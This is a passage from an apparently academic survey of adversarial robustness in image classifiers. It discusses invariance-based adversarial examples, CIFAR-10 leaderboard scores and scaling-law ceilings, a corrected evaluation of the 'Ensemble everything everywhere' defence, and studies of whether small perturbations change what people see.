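The proof is correct, but like any certificate it covers only h. In the terms from the example on the line, it limits the corrupted-instance risk to 13%. Each hand-made image on which the classifier disagrees with people is within the budget and shows h differing from f, so the error-region risk on those 50 digits is at least 88%. Fifty digits are too few for a precise estimate, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between 13% and 88%.

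Recent certificates still concern the model's output. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the norm used in earlier work with a gradual change in meaning. It calculates the points where the model's answer could switch and certifies that the answer stays the same between them.

### Why such a model does well on ordinary tests

A model that misses these changes can still score 99% on unmodified digits because the test set contains no digits altered in this way. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that even an infinitely large collection of such digits might not contain the images they had edited.

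Jacobsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding hardly affects ordinary digits and removes most changes smaller than 0.5, so the classifier is accurate and very robust. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes at 40% brightness, rounding makes the two images identical, so the classifier gives them the same label.

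Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to overly robust features, which predict the label within a data set and survive changes large enough to alter the true label. They suggest the number of pixels above half brightness as an example. A high count is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 don't destroy that signal, but it is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in handwriting generally.

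They made the idea precise with an artificial problem. Each input begins with two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. Cleaning a data set removes unusual cases, which can strengthen accidental correlations, so suppose that x₂ matches the label in 99% of the cleaned data. A model that looks only at the sign of x₂ is then 99% accurate. No change smaller than 1 can alter its answer, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99 is also 99%. But an attacker can reverse the true label by moving x₁ slightly more than 1/2, and can therefore make the model wrong on every input. Its error-region risk is 100%.

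A classifier for the same problem can also have the opposite fault. Besides x₁, the inputs contain many numbers that are each weakly related to the label, and the data include a few labelling mistakes, so x₁ is not a perfect guide. The most accurate classifier on the cleaned data uses all the numbers, and small shifts in the many weak ones add up and change its answer, as in the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues.

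If designers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can randomise it in the training data so that the model has to use something else. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on digits, training against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each image before adding an ℓ∞ perturbation. The resulting models agreed with people more often. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to reach. That is a good sign, because reaching it requires the model to give answers that people consider wrong. But the models trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

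Excessive invariance also occurs without robust training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples using a network that can run backwards. For each image, the network produces class scores and a remainder that it does not use for classification. They combined the scores of one photograph with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. The new image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes.

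They attributed this to the usual training loss, which a network can minimize by using only enough of the evidence to predict the label. To test this explanation, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position indicated the label. The network made no training errors, but it misclassified 57% of test digits that lacked the pixel. A modified loss, which penalizes leaving information about the class in the unused remainder, reduced this to 35%.

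The 2018 work did not limit the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because otherwise any ordinary 3 that a model mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance example for every 8 the model classifies correctly.

### A distance that follows the true label

A better measure of distance could in principle prevent both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, from any input, every input with the same true label is closer than every input with a different one. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a function that gives every input its true label.

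An aligned distance is enough to build a perfect classifier. The classifier stores one labelled image of each digit and gives a new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 7, the stored 7 must be nearer than the other nine, so the classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs in the same class and 1 between inputs in different classes.

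Anyone with an aligned distance would therefore not need the model they wanted to test with it. But the lemma covers only perfect alignment, and an imperfectly aligned distance can still be better than an ℓp norm.

The ℓ2 norm is far from aligned on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change of size 22. When they added random noise of the same sizes to the originals, the animals remained plainly recognisable. The norm can't separate the two kinds of change because it doesn't depend on where the change is. In a colour photograph 224 pixels square, a change of ℓ2 size 22 could move every value by about 14 of the 255 brightness steps, or it could move the values in a patch 42 pixels square by 30% of the brightness range and leave the rest unchanged. Any collection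 of photographs with small objects has this problem.

### Smaller budgets and other kinds of data

A defender of the usual assumption could reply that budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large. The hand edits give this some support, since reducing the budget from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the share of changed labels from 88% to 26%. A budget of 0.1 might eliminate nearly all label changes, but the human study covered only 0.3 and 0.4.

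Tramèr and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work. Mądry and colleagues had used 0.3, and the certified model's designers chose 0.4. People could still read the digits altered within Goodfellow and colleagues' budget of 0.25, but those alterations were designed to mislead a network. The same budget also allows alterations designed to mislead people. Meeting the 2ε condition doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because MNIST meets it at 0.3 and some labels still changed.

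Their other reply was that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. This is weaker evidence against small budgets, because the test images contained changes of 0.3 or more, far outside what those networks had trained for. The result shows a side effect of the training rather than a label change within the budget. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a single budget small enough for the easiest pair is stricter than the other pairs require.

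Another option is to train on images whose labels have changed. Rauter and colleagues first used the labels that the attack program assigned, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% because many of those labels were wrong. They then had ten people label 500 images and used the most common answer for each. Training on these together with ordinary attacked images gave 79% robust accuracy and 71% agreement with people. Robust accuracy was about 10 points lower than with plain adversarial training, and agreement with people was 13 points higher. An undefended network still agreed with people more often, at 80%.

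Critics can also object that MNIST is unusually simple. Tramèr and colleagues admitted that it can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. They expected the same trade-off on other datasets once strongly robust models existed for them.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, reported a related difficulty with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, models trained with plain adversarial training fell from 81% to 65% accuracy on unaltered images. They attributed the drop to training the model to keep the original label on images that no longer clearly fit it, such as a frog that an attack had made to look partly like a deer. Their method keeps the original label only for perturbations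 that a learned measure of visual similarity rates as minor. For stronger perturbations, the training target is a blend of the model's predictions for the original image and for a heavily altered one. No person labels these images during training, so the model's own predictions stand in for f.

The clearest evidence from outside images comes from networks of linked items, where researchers can calculate the correct answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial networks with two groups of nodes, in which members of the same group are more likely to be linked. The task is to work out a new node's group from its links and some noisy measurements. Because the researchers had set the probabilities, they could compute the more likely group before and after an attack, and they used that as the true label.

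When the measurements carried little information, adding three links to members of the other group changed the true label of 54% of nodes. Common threat models allow at least three such links. All the graph neural networks tested, which classify a node partly from its neighbours, kept their old answers even after enough links had been added to change the true label. For one standard type, this unwanted behaviour made up 30% of the measured robustness. Combining it with a method that spreads known labels along the links reduced the share to 21%. None of these models had received adversarial training.

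The 30% figure comes from an attack that chose links unlikely to change the model's answer. Under an attack designed to fool the model, the share was 11%. On real networks, nobody can calculate the true label, so Gosch and colleagues could only conjecture that the same happens there. They also found that the usual measure still ranked models in a consistent order under strong attacks, but under weak attacks, taking the true label into account could change the ranking considerably.

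## CIFAR-10: benchmark images that people also misclassify

The assumption is more plausible for CIFAR-10 photographs than for digits. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the 0.3 common for digits, and less than a sixth of the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between images with different labels. Even so, an attack can leave people unable to recognise a photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) collected every test image on which a standard attack succeeded against their most robust model. They judged that more than a quarter of the attacked versions no longer showed their original class.

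### The benchmark and its leaderboard

Each CIFAR-10 photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The test set has 10,000 photographs.

Because weak attacks make models look robust, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looking for any wrong answer and the other for particular wrong classes. Fast Adaptive Boundary searches for the nearest point at which the model changes its answer. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. A model counts as robust on a photograph only if all four attacks fail, and no person looks at the attacked photographs.

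The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy. In April 2026 it listed 98 defended models, and Bartoldson and colleagues' model was first with 73.71%. The ranking has changed little in two years. *VanillaBench* (2026) also counted 98 models, none dated later than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same model first. At least one published result is higher, the 74.97% that Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* for a vision transformer, a newer type of network than those at the top of the leaderboard. They measured it themselves, and the leaderboard does not include it.

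| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues (self-reported) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A fixed suite of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for one defence would find. According to the RobustBench home page, such tailored attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, so the leaderboard accepts only certain kinds of model. It also records a lower score when someone finds a stronger attack. The MeanSparse method would rank first with 75.28% if only AutoAttack counted, but a tailored attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The score of another model, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

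### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why the best scores on such simple photographs had barely passed 70%. Perhaps nobody had trained a large enough model on enough images. To find out, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

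L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only the loss E remains. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fit gave E = 0.48, A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer images raise E, to about 0.56 for one of the best generators available to the researchers.

They converted the loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own models:

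robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

Setting L to 0.48 gives about 90%, the predicted limit for an infinitely large model with unlimited perfect data. With E at 0.56, the limit is about 84%. Their record model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. For a model of that size and their image quality, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70, which further growth could not reduce below 0.56.

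Getting close to the limit would take far more computation than training the record model, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The paper estimates that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips of the time. Adversarial training accounts for part of this because, with ten attack steps per image, each round takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

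The figure of 90% is an extrapolation from models that scored no more than about 75%, and it depends on the formula. A more flexible formula, fitted to a wider range of image quality, gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a limit of about 87%. All the networks were WideResNets, and the researchers said that others should repeat the analysis with transformers. The result from Wu and colleagues is consistent with either limit, but it suggests that the type of network affects how much robustness a model can gain from a given amount of data.

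A formula of this kind can predict that errors will remain without identifying their cause. The researchers suspected that some of the attacked photographs no longer matched their labels, in which case a model could get them right only by luck.

### Which photographs people could not recognise

Under attack, the record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs, including 632 that it also misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked version of each of the 2,629 photographs, and then the clean version. They worked at home or in their offices over several days and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, also classified the attacked versions.

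Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The average scores in the table below are calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Attacked images | Number | Average person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All that defeated the model | 2,629 | 64% |
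| Valid | 1,902 | 83% |
| Invalid | 727 | 14% |

The rule makes it fairly easy for an attacked image to count as valid. A picture of a horse is valid even if two people confidently call it a dog, as long as the third confidently calls it a horse. Including GPT-4 can only have reduced the number of invalid images, because a fourth opinion cannot remove a correct answer. GPT-4 classified 44% of the images correctly. In a preliminary trial, its accuracy improved by about 5% when the prompt mentioned that some images might have been attacked.

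The researchers divided the invalid images into two kinds. In deceptive images (39% of the total, or about 284), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The other roughly 443 were ambiguous, with no clear object. In the deceptive examples that the paper prints, the attack seems to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to images of other things. One shows a horse that people and the model both took for a dog. The clean versions of the printed examples are much clearer, so the attack made those images hard to recognize.

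Deceptive images matter most for the assumption f(x) = f(x + β(x)). If people's answers define the true label, the leaderboard counts correct answers on these images as errors. Ambiguous images matter less because the old label no longer fits, but no other label clearly replaces it.

These photographs look different from the panda that an undefended network labels "gibbon", although the changes to them are also small. This is probably because an undefended network relies on many patterns that people do not use, so an attacker can exploit those and leave the visible object intact. Robust training removes much of this reliance, so the attacker must alter edges, textures and colours that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues pointed out that a more robust model therefore gives an attacker a better tool for making images that fool people.

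The problem can also arise during training. When the researchers altered the horse image with the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training, the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still teach a model to label it "horse". Addepalli and colleagues had blamed this kind of mismatch between label and appearance for the loss of accuracy at 16/255, and the horse image shows that it can occur at half that budget. The paper doesn't estimate how many training images are affected.

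### How much of the human error the attack caused

From the same answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the average person would score 90.46% on the attacked test set. They credited people with all 7,371 images that the model got right, then added the average number people got right among the other 2,629, about 1,675, for a total of 9,046. The estimate is very close to the 90% limit from the formula, and they took the agreement as support for both.

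The estimate favours people by assuming they would classify all 7,371 images correctly, though nobody in the study looked at those images. It would fall to 89.7% if people misclassified 1% of them, and to 86.8% if they misclassified 5%.

A more serious difficulty is that the attack was designed to fool the model, not the three people. The researchers acknowledged this in a footnote, where they described the human figures as a measure of how visible the correct classes remained. The formula's 90%, by contrast, refers to a model facing an attack designed for it. The two figures therefore measure different things, and their closeness could be a coincidence, especially as the more flexible formula gives 87%.

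People also misclassified some of the clean photographs, which were harder than average because the study included only photographs on which the model had failed. According to the paper, people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The drop gives a rough estimate of the attack's share of the errors.

The average person misclassified 954 of the attacked images. If the 25% drop in accuracy is in percentage points, accuracy on the clean versions was about 89%, which means 297 errors without the attack. The attack then accounts for the other 657, or 69% of the total. If the drop is relative to the clean score, clean accuracy was about 85%, which means 396 errors without the attack and 558, or 58%, because of it. These are net figures, since the attack may have made some images easier to label.

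By this estimate, the attack lowered the average person's accuracy from 96% or 97% on the full test set to 90.46%, a drop of about six percentage points. The remaining three or four points of error reflect photographs that people had trouble with even without the attack, some of which had no obvious label.

The same correction applies to the 727 invalid images. The researchers classified images as invalid using only people's answers to the attacked versions, so an image could count as invalid even if nobody had recognised the original. The attack probably made fewer than 727 photographs unrecognisable. A stricter rule would have required people to recognise the clean version but not the attacked one, and the researchers had collected the answers needed to apply it.

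The study had only three participants, so it cannot show how much people in general would differ. The participants also knew the purpose of the work and saw an on-screen invitation to guess the perturbed image. To gather more answers, the researchers put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label the attacked version of each image before the clean one. But they are first told that such changes trick people, with the horse as an example, so the quiz can hardly provide an unbiased estimate. Controlled experiments with outside viewers are better suited for that.

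### What removing the invalid images changes

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed dropping the invalid images from the benchmark. The model still gets 7,371 right, but out of 9,273 instead of 10,000, so its score rises to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises too.

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

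The model does worse than people by almost the same margin with and without the invalid images. Those images explain part of why the model scores below 100%, but not why it does worse than people. Of its 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on images that passed the validity rule, and the average person got 83% of those right. Most of the failures that the leaderboard counts against this model are therefore real errors, even though the assumption behind the count is false for some images.

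The deceptive images also limit the score any model could achieve. As in the example on the line, the usual measure counts even a perfect classifier as wrong wherever a permitted change alters the true label. The attack produced about 284 such photographs, although it was not designed to change what people see. If their originals clearly showed the right class, a perfect classifier could score at most about 97%. An attack designed for that purpose would probably produce more of them, as one did with digits, and so lower this limit further.

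Dropping 727 photographs would not produce a benchmark that works for every model, because which attacked images become invalid depends on the model under attack. For the longer term, the researchers recommended designing attacks that can only produce valid images.

The study also looked for label changes only where the model had failed, so it could show that the model's leaderboard score was too low, but not that it was too high. Tramèr and colleagues had found inflated scores on digits, where robust models kept the original label after people had started to see another. Researchers could test whether the same happens among the 7,371 successes by using a program that redraws photographs within a budget of 8/255, without using the model.

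### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Researchers disagreed about whether successful attacks on one defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", change an image's true label. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence in 2024. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and passes them through a network together. Classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score the possible classes. A procedure called CrossMax then rescales the scores and uses the third-highest for each class, which limits the influence of any one layer.

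The inventors claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Unlike nearly all defences that have survived scrutiny, this one did not need adversarial training. Unusually, if someone started with a blank image and changed it without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, the result had features that people recognised as cat-like. This suggested that the model relied on some of the same features as people.

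In November 2024, Florian Tramèr, who had led the study of digits, and three other researchers reported an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Their program ran in rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but a bug made it measure that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, or 63% of the brightness range.

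The attack did not test robustness at 8/255 because its rounds formed a chain of small steps, and such a chain can turn any photograph into any other.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) described how he found the mistake while trying to reproduce the result. The change he measured grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 15.8/255 in the second and 23.6/255 in the third. The attackers accepted the correction in December 2024, and Tramèr apologised publicly.

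They then published a corrected evaluation with a group that had been testing the defence independently (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*). This time, one program saved the attacked images and a separate one tested them against the original data. The defence still failed. The table shows its accuracy on 100 test images from each collection as the evaluators strengthened their attack.

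| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's robustness because of gradient masking, in which the gradients an attacker can compute do not point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The random noise made the loss vary between evaluations, and CrossMax made the problem worse. The evaluators replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model, and used the resulting images against the real defence. They also altered the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby,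 and found that the original evaluation's attack located it only 60% of the time.

Because the estimates are based on 100 images, sampling error could move the 11% for CIFAR-10 by about six points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the fall from 62%. Fort had measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a correctly limited attack of his own, and called the result preliminary. He used a stronger version of the defence than the one in the public code, so his figure and the evaluators' 14% are not directly comparable.

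Fort also wrote in his note that when properly limited attacks succeeded against his strong version, they often changed what people saw as well. He had shown two attacked CIFAR-100 images during a lecture at EPFL in Lausanne in November 2024. The attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the model's new answers. Fort concluded that researchers should ask whether a perturbation has altered the features people use before they count a changed answer as a failure.

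With only two images, the lecture can show that such cases exist but is weak evidence for how common they are. The note also doesn't give a count of the audience's answers or their answers to the clean images. The short list of options matters too, because someone who sees only a grey blur might choose "mountain" from it but would not have thought of it unprompted. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, ran five experiments to control for how researchers generate and select such images, which a lecture demonstration cannot do.

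Zhang and colleagues replied by examining the images from their own attack. They wrote that some of the changes were easy to interpret, including one that made the model classify a cat as a dog, but that others did not look meaningful. This was also an informal judgement, because they printed a selection of images and did not ask anyone to label them. An interpretable change also doesn't necessarily change people's answer. For example, a dog's muzzle may be faintly visible in a picture that everyone still calls a cat.

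They also noted that changes people can interpret, such as the cat-like features, do not prove that a model is robust. Many robust models produce such changes, but so did ME-Net, an earlier defence that turned out to be only slightly robust.

Label changes would have to be very common to save the original claim. Under the corrected attack, the defence classified about 11 of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly and 89 incorrectly. Restoring its accuracy to 62% by removing invalid images would mean discarding about 82 of those 89 failures. Bartoldson and colleagues found an invalid share of 28% in their study, and the same share here would raise the accuracy only to about 15%. The true share could be different, since they attacked another model and neither side had people label the 89 images.

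## Do people notice small perturbations, and do their answers change?

Fort and the evaluators could disagree about what the attacked images showed because neither had run a controlled test with viewers. Other researchers have run such tests, and they tested for three different effects. Suppose an attack pushes a photograph of a cat towards "dog". Viewers may notice that someone has altered the photograph, they may be slightly more likely to pick it when asked which of two pictures looks more like a dog, or they may call it a dog. If people's answers define the true label, only the third effect changes f.

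### Detecting the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people to find out how visible perturbations are at the usual budgets. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with an unaltered image and an attacked one. The attack budget was 8/255 in the first pair and only 1/255 in the second, to warn them that the task could be difficult. They then said whether each of 50 bird images, all 224 pixels square, was perturbed. These were ten photographs in five versions each: the clean original and attacked versions with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

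People almost always missed the smallest changes and also did poorly at 2/255. They detected a majority of the attacked images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, so a perturbation of 8/255 is not imperceptible in these photographs.

The survey made detection easier than it would be in ordinary life, because participants knew what to look for and saw five versions of every bird. Four out of five images were perturbed, and anyone who answered "perturbed" every time would have had a perfect detection rate, so the rate is informative only alongside how often people flagged clean images. But a habit of answering "perturbed" would raise the detection rate equally at every budget, so it cannot explain why the rate rose as the budget increased from 1/255 to 8/255.

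Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful, and that smaller attacks are more dangerous because a human operator would miss them. This assumes that an operator looks at the inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues had found few realistic attacks in which that mattered.

Two smaller studies found lower detection rates at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes perturbations meant to stop others from adapting an image generator to a person's photographs. Twenty-six volunteers saw original and perturbed photographs of faces side by side and said which was perturbed, or that they were the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes attacks on models that take both images and text. Viewers in that study judged 50 images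 one at a time, half of them clean.

| Study | Task | Detected at 8/255 | Detected at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Judge single photographs of birds | Over 80% | Not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Compare two photographs of a face | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | Judge single images | 27.4% | 42% |

Guessing among the three answers in the face study would give 33%. In the last study, viewers also made more mistakes on clean images when the budget was 8/255 than when it was 16/255, so some of the 27.4% were probably lucky guesses.

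Part of the spread comes from differences between attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* also compared four attacks that could each change every pixel by at most 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 were. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks but don't estimate how often people would notice the perturbations.

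Automatic measures of image quality cannot replace viewers. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports two such measures for budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It does not call any of the perturbations imperceptible, because a low score shows that the measured distortion is small, not that people cannot see it. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of networks as models of the brain, checked visibility more directly, using a pilot experiment to confirm that viewers could not detect noise of the size it used.

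### Biasing a choice

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported that perturbations designed to fool networks also influence people who see an image only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presented that experiment again, along with several new ones. Its larger team included all seven researchers from the 2018 paper.

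In the original experiment, 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between the true class and the class the attack had aimed for, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

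Any strong pattern laid over a briefly shown photograph could make it harder to recognise, so the experiment needed a control with the same amount of noise. The researchers flipped each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped perturbation contains the same values, so every Lp norm is unchanged, but it no longer lines up with the cat's ears or outline. Flipping also removes most of the perturbation's effect on networks. If people were reacting only to the amount of noise, both versions would cause the same number of mistakes.

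People chose the attacker's class more often when the perturbation was the right way up, by between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

The flipped control doesn't rule out other explanations. An upright perturbation may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one covers less important parts of the picture. When another 50 people did the cat and dog task with unlimited time, they made mistakes on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accepted that covered details might explain some of the effect. Because people could answer only "cat" or "dog", the experiment also couldn't show whether an attacked cat looked more like a dog or just less like a cat.

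The newer experiments used smaller budgets (2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255) and had no time limit. Each trial showed two versions of one photograph side by side, and participants chose the version that looked more like a named class. The table describes the three main designs, with an omelette as the example of a photograph that shows neither class. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50% in the direction the networks predicted.

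| Participants | The two versions | Question | Bias above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat pushed towards "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette pushed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks: more like a truck? | 5 to 7 points |

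Each design makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, an attack could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second flips the perturbation so that the two versions match statistically, but the unflipped version looked more distorted to people, who might have chosen it for that reason. A separate control experiment suggested that they did not. The third design gives the strongest evidence, because people answered differently about the same pair depending on the question. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures would have produced the same choice both times. However, the question hardly makes sense, since neither omelette looks like a cat, and according to Google DeepMind (2024), people typically felt that their choices were arbitrary.

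The bias grew with the budget but was measurable even at 2/255. At that budget in the third design, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Each person completed 96 trials besides the attention checks. If these were divided evenly among the four budgets, each person had 24 trials at 2/255, and 52% is about half a choice more than the 12 expected from guessing. Researchers can detect an effect this small only by pooling the answers of hundreds of people.

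People made relatively few errors when they classified single attacked images directly, even at 16/255. These experiments therefore give no reason to think that the true label changes at such budgets, at least for attacks of this kind. They do count against the stronger claim that a perturbation too faint to notice has no meaning for people. Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly at detecting changes of 2/255, yet in these experiments changes of that size swayed people's choices in a predictable direction. The comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different photographs and attacks, and neither measured detection and bias in the same viewers. If the comparison holds, a faint change could be enough to alter the most common answer for a picture that people already find hard to classify.

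Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for the features behind the bias. They compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, with those from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. At 16/255, people reliably chose the self-attention version as looking more like the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, often along edges in the original photograph, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). People also use edges to recognise objects, so an attack that relies on edges is more likely to affect them.

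### How the available answers affect agreement

Forced-choice tests can exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Dujmović and colleagues showed this by reanalysing a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess the label a network gave to a meaningless-looking picture. Most of the pictures were computer-generated patterns rather than altered photographs. They resembled no familiar object, but a network classified them with great confidence.

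In one of the original experiments, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, and close to 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Participants counted as agreeing if they matched the network's label on at least two pictures, and half of those with a single match were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing if they had all guessed at random. The average participant chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, but nobody chose it for even half of them.

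The researchers suspected that people were using simple features to rule out unsuitable answers. For example, the network classified one picture containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options are objects with nothing orange or curved about them, but much harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers tested ten pictures with 100 people in each condition and four labels per picture, so random guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. People picked that label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were chosen randomly, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared visible features with the picture. The network had selected from all 1,000 of its classes, with more than 99% confidence in every case.

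Agreement also depended heavily on the pictures. For new patterns resembling television static, people matched the networks only at chance level. Another test used pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. When people were given competing alternatives, they chose that label slightly less often than chance. A picture can therefore fool nearly every network without looking to a person like what the label describes.

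These results don't contradict the paired-choice experiments, which used small changes to real photographs and compared two versions of each. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the 2018 experiment had found a real bias, but emphasised that it was small. People's accuracy had dropped by less than 10%, whereas networks misclassified the same images with high confidence. Their work still shows why a count of matching answers is hard to interpret without knowing what other answers people could have given.

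### Changing the category people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by changing the kind of network used to generate the perturbations. Their four networks had the same architecture, but one had ordinary training and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to alter photographs of animals, pushing each image either away from its original category or towards a chosen new one.

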